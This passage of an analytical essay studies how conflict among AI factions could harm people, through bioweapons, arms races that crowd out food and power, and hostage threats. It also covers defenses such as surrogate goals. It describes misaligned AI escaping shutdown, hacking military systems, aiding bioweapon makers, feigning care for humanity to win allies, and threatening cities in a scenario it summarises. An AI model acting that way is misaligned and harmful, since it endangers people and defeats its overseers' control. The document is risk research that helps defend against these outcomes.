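The Covid-19 pandemic is an example of this delay. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December, so faster design would have saved almost no time. Governments could presumably shorten the trials in a worse emergency, and AI could help run factories, but people's bodies would still need time to respond to a vaccine, and researchers would need time to see whether it was safe.

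Hendrycks and colleagues also think biological weapons favor the attacker. Pathogens multiply on their own, so the damage grows while defenders are still preparing a response, and many viruses have no cure.

Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is more optimistic. His *My response to AI 2027* addresses a scenario in which a misaligned AI system kills people with biological weapons after a few years of extremely fast industrial growth. He objects that the scenario gives all the benefits of that growth to the attacker. If the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings by then. These defenses avoid the delay that worries Bengio and colleagues, since a filter doesn't need redesigning for each new virus.

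Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied to this kind of argument in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He thinks people rarely build defenses in advance. AI chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of those delusions. He added that governments did not even stop risky virus research after Covid-19.

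Buterin is probably right about what is technically possible, and Yudkowsky about what people usually do. Buterin's defenses also require a second AI that wants people to live, or at least one whose owners do. If both factions in a war were indifferent to people, neither would have much reason to provide defenses such as filters in schools.

The same example is a problem for the assumption discussed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one. If this is true, people who control half the world's resources, with trustworthy AI to help them, should be able to keep about half the influence. But they can't retaliate against an epidemic by starting another, because pathogens don't infect machines. They must also spend resources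 on hospitals, food stores and filters, while the misaligned AI can spend the equivalent resources on weapons.

### Reasons to choose other weapons

The best protection for people may be that AI systems need them. Bengio and colleagues expect that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots become as dexterous and common as humans. If the deaths in the earlier example also deprived the faction of labor worth 8, the result would be 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, and the weapon would no longer be worth using, even though the faction still gives no weight to human life.

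Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, relies partly on the same point. He and two colleagues concluded that to exterminate humanity, an AI would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the necessary weapons, get people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to carry on without people. They thought that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI fired every warhead. They considered disease a more plausible route to extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

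Those conditions for extinction are hard to meet, but a catastrophe would require much less. A faction at war could cause one without aiming at extinction or being able to manage without people forever. It might only need to get through the war with the machines and spare parts it already had. It might also depend on a few thousand skilled workers, whom it could shelter while leaving everyone else exposed. Dependence on human labor protects those workers, but it protects other people only to the extent that the workers need farmers, doctors and families.

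A faction that uses a pulse weapon puts its own machines at risk. *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a page by CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, describes effects that range from very local to continental. A faction that set off a pulse across a continent could damage its own hardware there, along with the factories that would have to replace it. Shielding reduces the risk, but the faction could overlook some equipment. CISA also mentions smaller, non-nuclear devices, whose effects would be easier to confine to a rival's buildings and would harm fewer bystanders.

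More precise weapons may work better. An epidemic takes weeks to spread and might miss the few people who matter to the rival. A cyber attack can reach the rival's computers directly, sometimes within hours, as in AISI's tests. If a war lasted a few days, a faction that released a disease on the first day would probably have won or lost before most victims fell ill.

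## Arms races that take the resources people live on

A faction preparing for war can harm people by taking resources they need, even before it uses any weapon. When one buyer takes more of a scarce resource, everyone else gets less of it or pays more, which economists call crowding out.

Crowding out can kill people even without any fighting. Suppose two factions build gas turbines to power their weapons factories, and both outbid everyone else for natural gas. Nitrogen fertilizer plants need the same gas, and roughly half of the world's people eat food that depends on their product. The plants close, farmers in poor countries can't afford the remaining fertilizer, and the next harvest is smaller. Similar closures happened in August 2022, when high gas prices led European producers to shut about 70% of their capacity for ammonia, the main ingredient in nitrogen fertilizer. Europe could buy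 fertilizer from other regions, which would not be possible if the shortage were worldwide.

An arms race between AI factions harms people only to the extent that the factions take more resources than they would have taken without rivals. The same reasoning applies to human military spending. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) quotes a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower called every gun and warship "a theft from those who hunger and are not fed," which is true only if someone would otherwise have spent the money on food.

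### How much rivals spend on arms

Economists have a standard model for this, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out in detail. Two factions compete for a prize worth V, such as a continent's mines and power stations. One spends a on arms and the other spends b. Each faction's chance of winning is its share of total arms spending, so the first wins with probability a/(a + b). It pays for its arms whether it wins or loses, so its expected gain is

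V × a/(a + b) − a

If the first faction spends one more unit, its expected winnings rise by V × b/(a + b)². It keeps spending until that increase falls to 1, the same amount as the extra unit it spends. The factions are equal, so both spend the same amount, x. Then V × x/(2x)² = 1, which gives x = V/4. Together they spend V/2, half of what they are fighting over.

Each faction can expect to gain V/4, which is half the prize minus the V/4 it spent on arms. If neither had armed, each could have expected V/2. But neither can safely stop arming, because a faction that spends nothing loses the whole prize to a rival that spends anything at all.

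By the same steps, each of n equal rivals spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they use up (n − 1)/n of the prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* proves that this is the only stable outcome.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

AI would presumably make weapons cheaper to design and build, but in this model that frees no resources for anyone else. Under Corchón's formula, if the price of a weapon halves, every rival buys twice as many.

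The waste can also be worse than the table shows. Under the rule above, a faction that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of two to one. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that if spending twice as much gave odds of four to one, even two rivals would use up the whole prize. Fights between software systems may well be this lopsided, since a faction that finds a flaw first might take over all of its rival's machines at once.

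Real countries spend far less than half of their output on arms. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, military spending came to about 2.3% of the world economy in 2023. The most likely explanation is that countries contest only a small part of each other's wealth. If just under 5% of world output were contested, the formula for two rivals would predict roughly this level of spending. Laws, borders and habit keep countries from fighting over the rest, and it is unclear what would similarly restrain AI factions after a takeover.

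A second model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas fits this case better. Each side divides its resources between arms and useful goods, and the winner takes everything that both have produced. Two equal sides each put half their resources into arms. If one side has 120 units and the other 80, each still puts 50 into arms, which is 42% of the stronger side's resources and 63% of the weaker side's. People who live off the weaker faction's resources would therefore lose a larger share of them.

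In the model, being more productive also makes a side more likely to lose. A side that produces goods efficiently gives up more goods for each weapon it makes, so it makes fewer weapons. If two sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the more productive side wins only one time in three. A faction that was good at growing food would tend to lose to one that was good at little besides fighting.

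### What sparing people costs a competitor

An AI system without rivals would give up very little by keeping people alive. Redwood Research estimates that doing so would probably delay the system's industrial expansion by less than a month. The system would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, because nearly all of those are in space and will still be there a month later. Even leaving Earth's environment intact would probably mean giving up less than a billionth. Such a system would therefore have enough reason to spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly.

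Redwood Research lists several exceptions. The system might be so impatient that a month matters to it, or it might never get around to such a minor priority. The exception that bears on arms races is a massive industrial race among several AI systems that can't coordinate, where any system that spared people would lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

Competition could turn a trivial delay into a serious one. Suppose two equal factions each double their industrial capacity every month, and one holds back for a month to spare people. Its rival is then twice its size. If both put the same proportion into arms, the careful faction's chance of winning drops from one half to one third. That expected loss of a sixth of the prize is more than a hundred million times the billionth that a lone ruler would lose. A faction would have to care about people a great deal to accept it.

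This depends heavily on how fast capacity grows. If it doubled once a year instead of once a month, the same delay would lower the faction's chance only to about 48.6%, and a fairly modest concern for people might be enough for the faction to accept the delay.

A faction could also leave people their farmland and power stations and build somewhere else, without having to stop building for a month. Early in a race it would give up a lot by doing this, because farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land and the human economy is most of what there is to seize. Later it might give up very little. The food that eight billion people eat contains about a twentieth as much energy as the world economy uses now, which would be a tiny fraction of the energy used by an economy a thousand times larger. If so, people are in most danger from a race in its first years, when the factions are still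 small enough to need what people have.

One faction's restraint may also achieve nothing by itself. If a faction avoids polluting a river but a rival upstream does not, the people downstream still lose their water, and the careful faction falls behind in the arms race.

### Military spending and civilian food in the Second World War

The Second World War shows how much governments will commit to a war when they think everything is at stake. The figures in the table are estimates for 1943 by the economic historian Mark Harrison, who published the standard comparison in 1998.

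| Country | Military share of national income | Civilian food |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | Rations mostly held up until the last winter of the war |
| Soviet Union | 61% | Severe hunger, even in towns far from the front |
| Britain | 55% | Dull, but enough |
| United States | 43% | About as good as before the war, or better |

These shares are close to the half that the contest model predicts for two equal rivals, but the match is weak evidence for the model because the war had more than two sides and they were far from equal. The figures do show that modern economies can go from a peacetime share of a few percent to about half within a few years.

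Whether people go hungry depends on more than the military share. Britain's share was only six percentage points below the Soviet Union's, yet Britain had no famine at home. It started out richer, plowed up about six million acres of grassland, and rationed food strictly. The Soviet Union lost much of its best farmland to the German army, while its own army took men and horses from the remaining farms and its tractor factories switched to tanks. Its grain harvest fell from about 96 million tons in 1940 to 27 million in 1942, according to official figures.

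Germany kept its civilians fed partly by taking food from the countries it occupied, so much of the hardship fell on people there. The United States economy grew so fast that the army could take more than two fifths of national income without leaving civilians much worse off.

All four governments needed workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to feed their people that an AI faction might lack. The Soviet government explicitly rationed food according to this need, giving a factory worker more bread than a dependent without a job. People a government needed less could fare much worse.

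### The Bengal famine of 1943

The 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, probably killed two to three million people through hunger and disease. Japanese aircraft had bombed Calcutta, but the fighting killed only a small fraction as many people.

Japan conquered Burma in 1942, which ended Bengal's rice imports from there. To hinder an invasion, British officials then removed rice stocks and tens of thousands of boats from the Bengal coast. Without the boats, fishermen lost their living and traders could no longer move grain easily. The government paid for much of its military spending by printing money, and the price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Officials secured cheap food for the city's war industries and their workers, whom they called "priority classes." Farm laborers, whose wages had not kept up with prices, could not buy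 enough food to survive.

Outside help came slowly. Early in 1943 the British government cut sailings to the Indian Ocean by more than half to supply Britain and its armies, and it then refused or only partly granted several requests to ship grain to India.

Historians disagree about how much of the famine the war caused. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. On this view, the famine happened mainly because war spending had priced the rural poor out of the market, which would make Bengal an almost pure case of crowding out.

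Mark Tauger, a historian of agriculture, objects that Sen's figures come from officials' forecasts. A cyclone in October 1942 and a fungal disease had ruined much of the rice crop, and Tauger thinks the shortage was far larger than Sen thought. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also finds a real shortage but blames the authorities for putting the war ahead of relief. Madhusree Mukerjee holds Churchill personally responsible, while Churchill's defenders point to the ships that Germany was sinking.

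The evidence for a serious harvest failure seems strong, so Sen's account is probably too simple. But a peacetime government could have imported grain, as governments in India had done before. Even if the storm and the disease created the shortage, the war removed most of the usual ways of dealing with it. This reading may be more useful for understanding the danger from AI factions. An arms race could cause a famine without taking all of people's food, by leaving them with no reserves, ships or money to cope with an ordinary bad harvest.

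Bengal also shows how little it helps people to live inside a productive war economy unless that economy needs them. Calcutta's factory workers and the laborers who starved a day's journey away lived under the same government. (Famines in other wars had different causes, blockade among them.)

### Competition without weapons

Rivals may leave people without resources even if none of them buys arms. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several versions of a story in which this happens. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, in mining, construction, power and manufacturing, and supply the public with plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries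 with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people realize that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. Resources that people need but the machines don't run out, first farmland, then drinking water and finally oxygen.

In some versions of Critch's scenario, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. Critch's point is that competitive pressure produces this outcome no matter which company takes which step, so fixing or shutting down one AI system wouldn't prevent it.

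In the fastest version, three automated organizations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day. When one organization pulls ahead, the three agree to divide the planet into sectors to avoid a conflict. Each then expands and fortifies its own sector as fast as it can, in case the others attack later. People die even though the organizations never fight, because the agreement divides the land without slowing the race to use it.

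A good objection to these stories is that a company that faithfully served its shareholders could automate as thoroughly as its competitors, trade in the same network, earn about as much, and spend the profits on its owners' food and water. Competition forces companies to produce efficiently, but it doesn't obviously force them to starve the people they work for. The stories therefore seem to need another assumption, such as misaligned systems, owners who lose control, or a race so close that any company that pays out profits falls behind. The contest model describes the last of these, because each rival in it gains by putting more into arms as long as the others do.

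Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence ends. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through investments or government payments but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable while the economy booms, though entertainment might be almost free. States would have little power to stop this if each feared falling behind a rival that handed more decisions to AI.

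This fits the wartime record fairly well, since the British government fed the people whose labor and loyalty it needed and neglected subjects it needed less. But the account requires AI to replace nearly all human labor while chip factories, power grids and governments keep working. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If AI damaged the economy badly enough, it might also damage the industry that builds AI, which would limit how far the machines could expand. People might still go hungry in the collapse.

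### Data centers, electricity and military AI in 2026

Data centers already compete with households for electricity. The clearest case is PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when needed. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $16.6 billion of these payments for the two years starting in June 2025, more than half of the total, to existing and expected data centers. That is about $125 a year for each resident, although businesses pay part of it.

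New demand doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Prices jump when demand grows faster than power stations are built, as happened on the PJM grid.

Memory chips are another example. Manufacturers shifted production toward AI servers in late 2025, and the price of memory for ordinary computers and phones rose sharply over the following winter.

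Spending on AI is large but still a small part of the economy. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, roughly half a percent of world output, mostly in data centers. Military AI spending is smaller. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, a little over 1% of its total request of about $1 trillion.

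This is weak evidence about AI factions. It confirms that computing can crowd out other uses when supply is slow to respond, but economists would have expected that of any fast-growing industry. The companies involved sell to people, pay for what they use, and obey regulators who can make them bring their own power stations or switch off during a shortage. No rival would destroy them for using less electricity. The modest harm so far is also weak evidence of how much harm to expect if those conditions no longer held.

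### Growth, property and agreements

The most hopeful objection is that economic growth could make up for what the arms race takes. If ten factions put 90% of output into arms while the economy grew tenfold, the remaining 10% would be as large as today's entire economy. Growth kept Americans well fed in a similar way during the war in 1943.

But the remainder would belong to the factions, and they might not spend it on people. Factories can also multiply much faster than fertile land or fresh water, so an economy ten times larger might have no more wheat. And a richer world is a bigger prize, so in the contest model arms spending grows with it. Growth would probably protect people only if someone with power made sure they got a share.

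People might secure that share themselves if they kept their property. Someone who owned a thousandth of a vastly larger economy could easily buy food, even at very high prices. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and keeping property may be the best protection available before a takeover. But it only helps if somebody enforces property rights. A faction fighting for survival would be tempted to seize what it needed, as governments at war have often done with boats, grain and horses.

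Useful labor would protect some people too, as it might in an epidemic, but only until machines could do their jobs.

The remaining hope is that rivals agree to limit their arms. Both factions in the two-sided contest would double their expected gain if both disarmed, so they have a strong reason to try. But *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) explains that where nobody can enforce a contract on arms, rivals have to arm even if they settle peacefully, because the better-armed side gets more in the settlement. A peaceful settlement therefore avoids the losses from fighting, but the rivals still use up resources on weapons.

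Alliances can reduce what rivals use up by fighting, but large ones may save little or nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze groups whose members first fight other groups together and then fight one another over the winnings. Their formula implies that ten separate rivals would use up 90% of the prize. If they paired off, they would use up only 70%, since each partner leaves some of the fighting to the other. Two alliances of five would use up 82%, and a single alliance of all ten would use up 90%, all of it in fighting among its members. Larger alliances do better if their members can commit to sharing what they win.

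Patience may also work against an agreement. It would make a lone ruler safer for people, because a faction that cares about the distant future loses almost nothing by sparing them for a month once it has won. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that rivals who value the future highly may prefer to fight now, because a victory saves them from arming against each other indefinitely.

States have managed to limit arms for a time. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets, and the limits lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. Battleships suited a treaty because nobody could build one in secret. The signatories soon began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

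An agreement to spare people could be easier to keep than an agreement to disarm. Factions might hide weapons or computing capacity from one another, but satellite images can show whether a wheat field has become a factory. If every faction left the same amount of land and water for people, none would be at a disadvantage, and each would give up about as little as a lone ruler would by sparing people. At least one faction would still have to care enough about people to propose the agreement.

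## People as hostages in threats between AI systems

A hostage is someone whom one party threatens to influence another. For example, a bank robber might point a gun at a cashier to make the police outside meet his demands. He has no quarrel with the cashier, and would have no reason to threaten her if the police didn't care whether she lived.

A conflict between AI factions could make hostages of many people. Suppose one faction wants a rival's data center and knows the rival cares about the people of a nearby city. The faction could threaten to poison the city's water unless the rival hands over the data center.

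When an AI faction threatens a city to coerce a rival, the harm to people there is collateral only in a loose sense, because the faction intends it even though its conflict is with the rival. The threat depends on people being in danger, so the faction has no use for a method of attack that would spare them.

### Who can become a hostage

A threat against people works only if the rival values them or depends on someone who does. A faction indifferent to people might still run on servers a government provides. Threatening that government's citizens could persuade the government to switch the faction off.

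An AI system might also threaten people because it mistakenly believes that its target cares about them. A misaligned system might claim to care about humanity to win allies, and an enemy that believed the claim might threaten people to put pressure on it. The system would refuse to give in, and the enemy might carry out the threat before discovering that the system did not care about the hostages.

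An AI faction's concern for people therefore keeps it from starving them through neglect, but also lets its rivals use them as hostages. These effects need not be equal. Redwood Research's estimates imply that even very slight concern could be enough for an AI system without rivals to spare people. Slight concern also gives an enemy little leverage. If a faction would give up only a thousandth of its resources to save a city, an enemy can't gain more than that by threatening the city. A faction that cares a great deal about people is the most vulnerable to hostage-taking, and is also the kind people would most want on their side.

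The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such threats in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. He points out that force can work against a flood or a field of weeds, but hurting requires a victim with something to lose. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," he writes. Hurting gains the attacker nothing directly and is useful only for changing what somebody does, so the target must expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving in.

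The weaker side can have this power to hurt, because destroying things is cheaper than making them. In a preface in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling notes that a country can destroy more with $20 billion of nuclear weapons than it can create with $20 billion of foreign investment. A faction with no hope of winning a war might still be able to start an epidemic.

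### Mutual hostages and human shields

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held the other's population hostage. Either could destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither dared to start a war. Some strategists concluded that missiles that could hit only cities were safer than missiles accurate enough to hit other missiles, because nobody could win a war by firing them first. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited defenses against missiles, and so agreed to leave most of their own people exposed.

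Ancient rulers exchanged hostages to make their treaties more believable. Such an exchange requires each side to hold something the other values. If an aligned AI system faces a faction that is indifferent to people, only the faction can use people as hostages. The aligned system could threaten the faction's machines in return, which might deter it, but the faction would be risking hardware that it could rebuild.

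Human shields are hostages a defender keeps near a target so that an enemy won't attack it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein's government held hundreds of foreigners, many of them at industrial and military sites that it expected the United States to bomb. It released them in December, a few weeks before the bombing began.

An AI faction could use people as hostages without detaining them, by renting space in downtown office buildings or hiding copies of its software in a hospital's server room. This would protect it only from enemies that value people. An indifferent enemy would destroy the building anyway and kill the people inside. A faction that chose its sites to deter an aligned opponent could therefore get people killed by a different one.

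### A bargain over Earth and space

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed story about a bargain of this kind. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin answered with his argument about air filters and sensors.

The story has three main AI systems. Elara-3 is an aligned American system. Agent-4 is misaligned and escaped from its American developer after the president ordered the company to shut it down. Deep-2, also misaligned, effectively runs China's leading AI company. Agent-4 offers itself to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Many countries put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it hacks other countries' military software. It also helps terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses.

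Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because the United States has much more computing power. They hope for a war among humans that would improve their chances. In December 2027 Iranian drones strike an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates. (The scenario dates from the start of 2026, before real Iranian drones hit data centers there.) Elara-3 persuades the US government to respond with restraint, and the war doesn't happen.

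The two misaligned systems then contact Elara-3 directly. They reveal that they have conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use all of them to try to seize control, but would rather make a deal. They offer to let Elara-3 do what it likes with Earth, which they care little about, if it shares the rest of the universe. After negotiations, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies.

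Agent-4 and Deep-2 thus take three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons. Elara-3 dreads the death and destruction a war would cause. Like the humans it represents, it would also rather have a small share for certain than gamble on getting everything. Its opponents are closer to neutral about risk, because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing and value the possible prize enormously.

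The deal harms people even though nobody carries out the threat. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, but the special chips it needs take most of a year to make. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity and search for hidden laboratories and data centers, and the economy falls into disarray.

The threat in the story is only partly hostage-taking. Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you, and this threat involves both. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would release their viruses to win a war, and the deaths would help them win. But they get such a large share of space partly because the other side cares about the victims. Harm that would have been a means of fighting, or a side effect of it, can work like a hostage threat if a negotiating party fears it.

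The story's creators have doubts about it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds it a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. The author chose an ending in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to work out. The story therefore shows how such a bargain might go, but gives little evidence that one is likely.

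### How the dread of deaths shifts a bargain

A numerical example can isolate the effect of the hostages. Two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, are bargaining over resources worth 100. If they fight, the aligned system has an 80% chance of winning everything and the misaligned one has a 20% chance. Each would also lose equipment worth 5 in a war.

If nobody cared about deaths, the aligned system could expect 80 − 5 = 75 from a war, and the misaligned one 20 − 5 = 15. These add up to 90, so a peaceful deal saves 10. If they split that saving evenly, the aligned system gets 80 and the misaligned one 20, in proportion to their strength.

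Now suppose the war would kill many people and the aligned system counts those deaths as a loss. The misaligned system's weapons and chances of winning stay the same.

| Aligned system's loss from the deaths | What it expects from war | What the misaligned system expects | Aligned system's share in an even deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 110 | −35 | 15 | 25 |

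The aligned system loses one unit of resources for every two units of dread. To end up with a quarter, as in the story, it would have to regard the deaths as slightly worse than losing the entire prize. That isn't absurd if the prize is distant galaxies and billions of people would die.

The example leaves out risk aversion, which would lower the aligned system's share even if a war killed nobody. A system that preferred a guaranteed 60 to an 80% chance of 100 would accept a poor deal even without hostages. The story doesn't show how much of Elara-3's concession comes from risk aversion and how much from concern for the hostages.

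An even split is also an assumption. In the last row, both systems would prefer any division to war so long as the misaligned system gets at least 15. The aligned system could offer 20 and refuse to offer more. Fighting would bring its opponent only 15 on average, so the opponent would do better to accept. The result then depends on whether the aligned system believes its opponent would fight anyway.

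### When a threat is credible

Once a target has refused, carrying out a threat usually gains the threatener nothing. It also uses up weapons, and killing the hostages removes the leverage they provided. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, adds that it can damage the threatener's reputation and provoke reactions from third parties. A faction that poisoned a city might drive every neutral government to join its enemy. The threatener often knows more about these drawbacks than the target does, which makes a bluff hard to recognize.

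Some threats are believable anyway. A faction that expects to bargain with many rivals may carry out one threat so that the others take its later threats seriously. A faction that expects its rivals to destroy it soon has little to lose by carrying out a threat, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 are close to that position.

AI systems may also be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a system that hands a task to another AI with fixed instructions that outsiders can inspect. If the instructions are to release a virus unless the rival pays, the rival can't count on the threatener to back down.

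This ability can help systems cooperate, because it makes promises as believable as threats. It can also cause a disaster that was only meant as a threat. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each learns what the other has done only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out, so that together they demand 120% of the resource. Either could add a condition that cancels its demand if the other has done the same, but a rival that knew about the condition could exploit it by demanding more.

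DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* doesn't assume that capable systems will settle on compatible demands. The systems choose their commitments while uncertain about each other's, and may even shut off their own sources of information so that a rival's early commitment can't influence them. If both do this, they risk making incompatible commitments. The danger to hostages comes mostly from such mistakes, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

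### Outcomes worse than death

A faction that makes threats has a reason to make its hostages suffer, because its leverage grows with the other side's dread, and a reason to keep them alive. This is why Turchin and Denkenberger's example of one AI system threatening another was about torture. A faction that is indifferent to people might kill them, but it would have no reason to make them suffer.

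The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, considers this one of the most important dangers from AI. It thinks strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event can rank high if it would be bad enough. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but if AI systems were able to create suffering minds in software, the amount could be very large because the number of hostages would not depend on how many people existed.

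Nobody has a good estimate of the probability either. The harm would occur only if the threatener could cause such suffering, its rival cared, and bargaining failed. The main argument for taking the risk seriously is that the harm has almost no upper limit, whereas an AI system indifferent to people could do no worse than kill everyone. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes looking for early signs by testing current AI systems for traits that would make them more likely to end up in catastrophic conflicts.

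### Refusing to give in

The simplest defense is never to give in to threats. A faction that knows a threat won't work has no reason to make it. In the numerical example, the aligned system would bargain as if the deaths didn't count and offer 20, which is what its opponent could have expected without hostages.

If the policy fails, the hostages are harmed. An opponent that didn't believe the aligned system, or had already committed to fight for more than 20, would start the war. The aligned system would then expect −35, compared with 25 if it had given in.

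Governments have some experience with this policy. In 2017 researchers at the think tank New America compared Western hostages of jihadist groups. About four in five hostages from European Union countries went free, compared with about one in four from the United States. Several of the European countries reportedly paid ransoms, while the United States refused to. The researchers found no clear evidence that refusing to pay had protected Americans from kidnapping. The comparison is rough, because different groups held the hostages and some wanted Americans for reasons other than money. Kidnappers may also have doubted that the United States would always refuse. An AI system might be able to remove such doubt about its own policy by showing its code.

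Even a perfectly believable refusal could provoke an attack. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that threateners might punish a system for adopting a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing the same. A system that refuses threats must also be able to recognize them, and Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to tell a threat from an ordinary offer to trade. The proposal from Agent-4 and Deep-2, for example, was partly a threat and partly an offer to trade.

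### Surrogate goals

Another defense is to make threats harmless when they do happen. Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann published it the following year. An AI system takes on an extra goal that nobody really cares about, and treats threats against that goal as seriously as threats against people. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across from existing. An enemy that wanted a data center could then threaten to make the sphere, and if the bargaining failed, it would make the sphere instead of killing people.

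The system would give in as often as before, so surrogate goals don't protect its resources. Baumann regards this as an advantage, because a threatener that loses nothing from the change has no reason to punish it.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless equivalent that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The models were supposed to give in to both threats equally often.

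Simply explaining the idea to a model worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first checked whether it faced a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing anything about surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the models' decisions changed by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after extra training.

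The models were several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. A more important limitation is that the experiment tested only the target's behavior. No threatener had to decide whether to threaten the money or the restaurant, and the defense depends on that choice.

A threatener might still target people because, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, it may privately know that killing them would be easier for it than carrying out the substitute threat. It may also doubt that the surrogate goal is real, because observers usually learn what a system values by watching what it puts effort into, and a system with a good surrogate goal puts almost no effort into that goal in ordinary life. Baumann suggests that developers might avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

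Human hostages pose a harder problem, because many others care about them. Baumann considers a woman whose relatives also want her to live. A threat to kill her would put pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere would put pressure only on her. A threat against a city likewise puts pressure on its government, its allies and every AI system that serves them. All of them would need suitable surrogate goals, and a government might struggle to justify to voters why it gave up territory to stop someone from making a sphere. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention threats that involve a third party as an unsolved difficulty.

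The defense also fails when killing is useful in itself. Agent-4 and Deep-2 threatened a war in which their viruses would help them win, but making platinum spheres would not help them take over the world.

### Agreements about what happens when bargaining fails

Surrogate goals are one example of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Others would limit or replace the war itself. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, both may try to seize power, but without using a doomsday device. They could also agree to simulate the war and accept the result. DiGiovanni cites single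 combat between champions as a historical precedent.

In the numerical example, both systems would do better in a simulated war than in a real one. The aligned system could expect 80 and the misaligned one 20, since nobody would die and no equipment would be lost.

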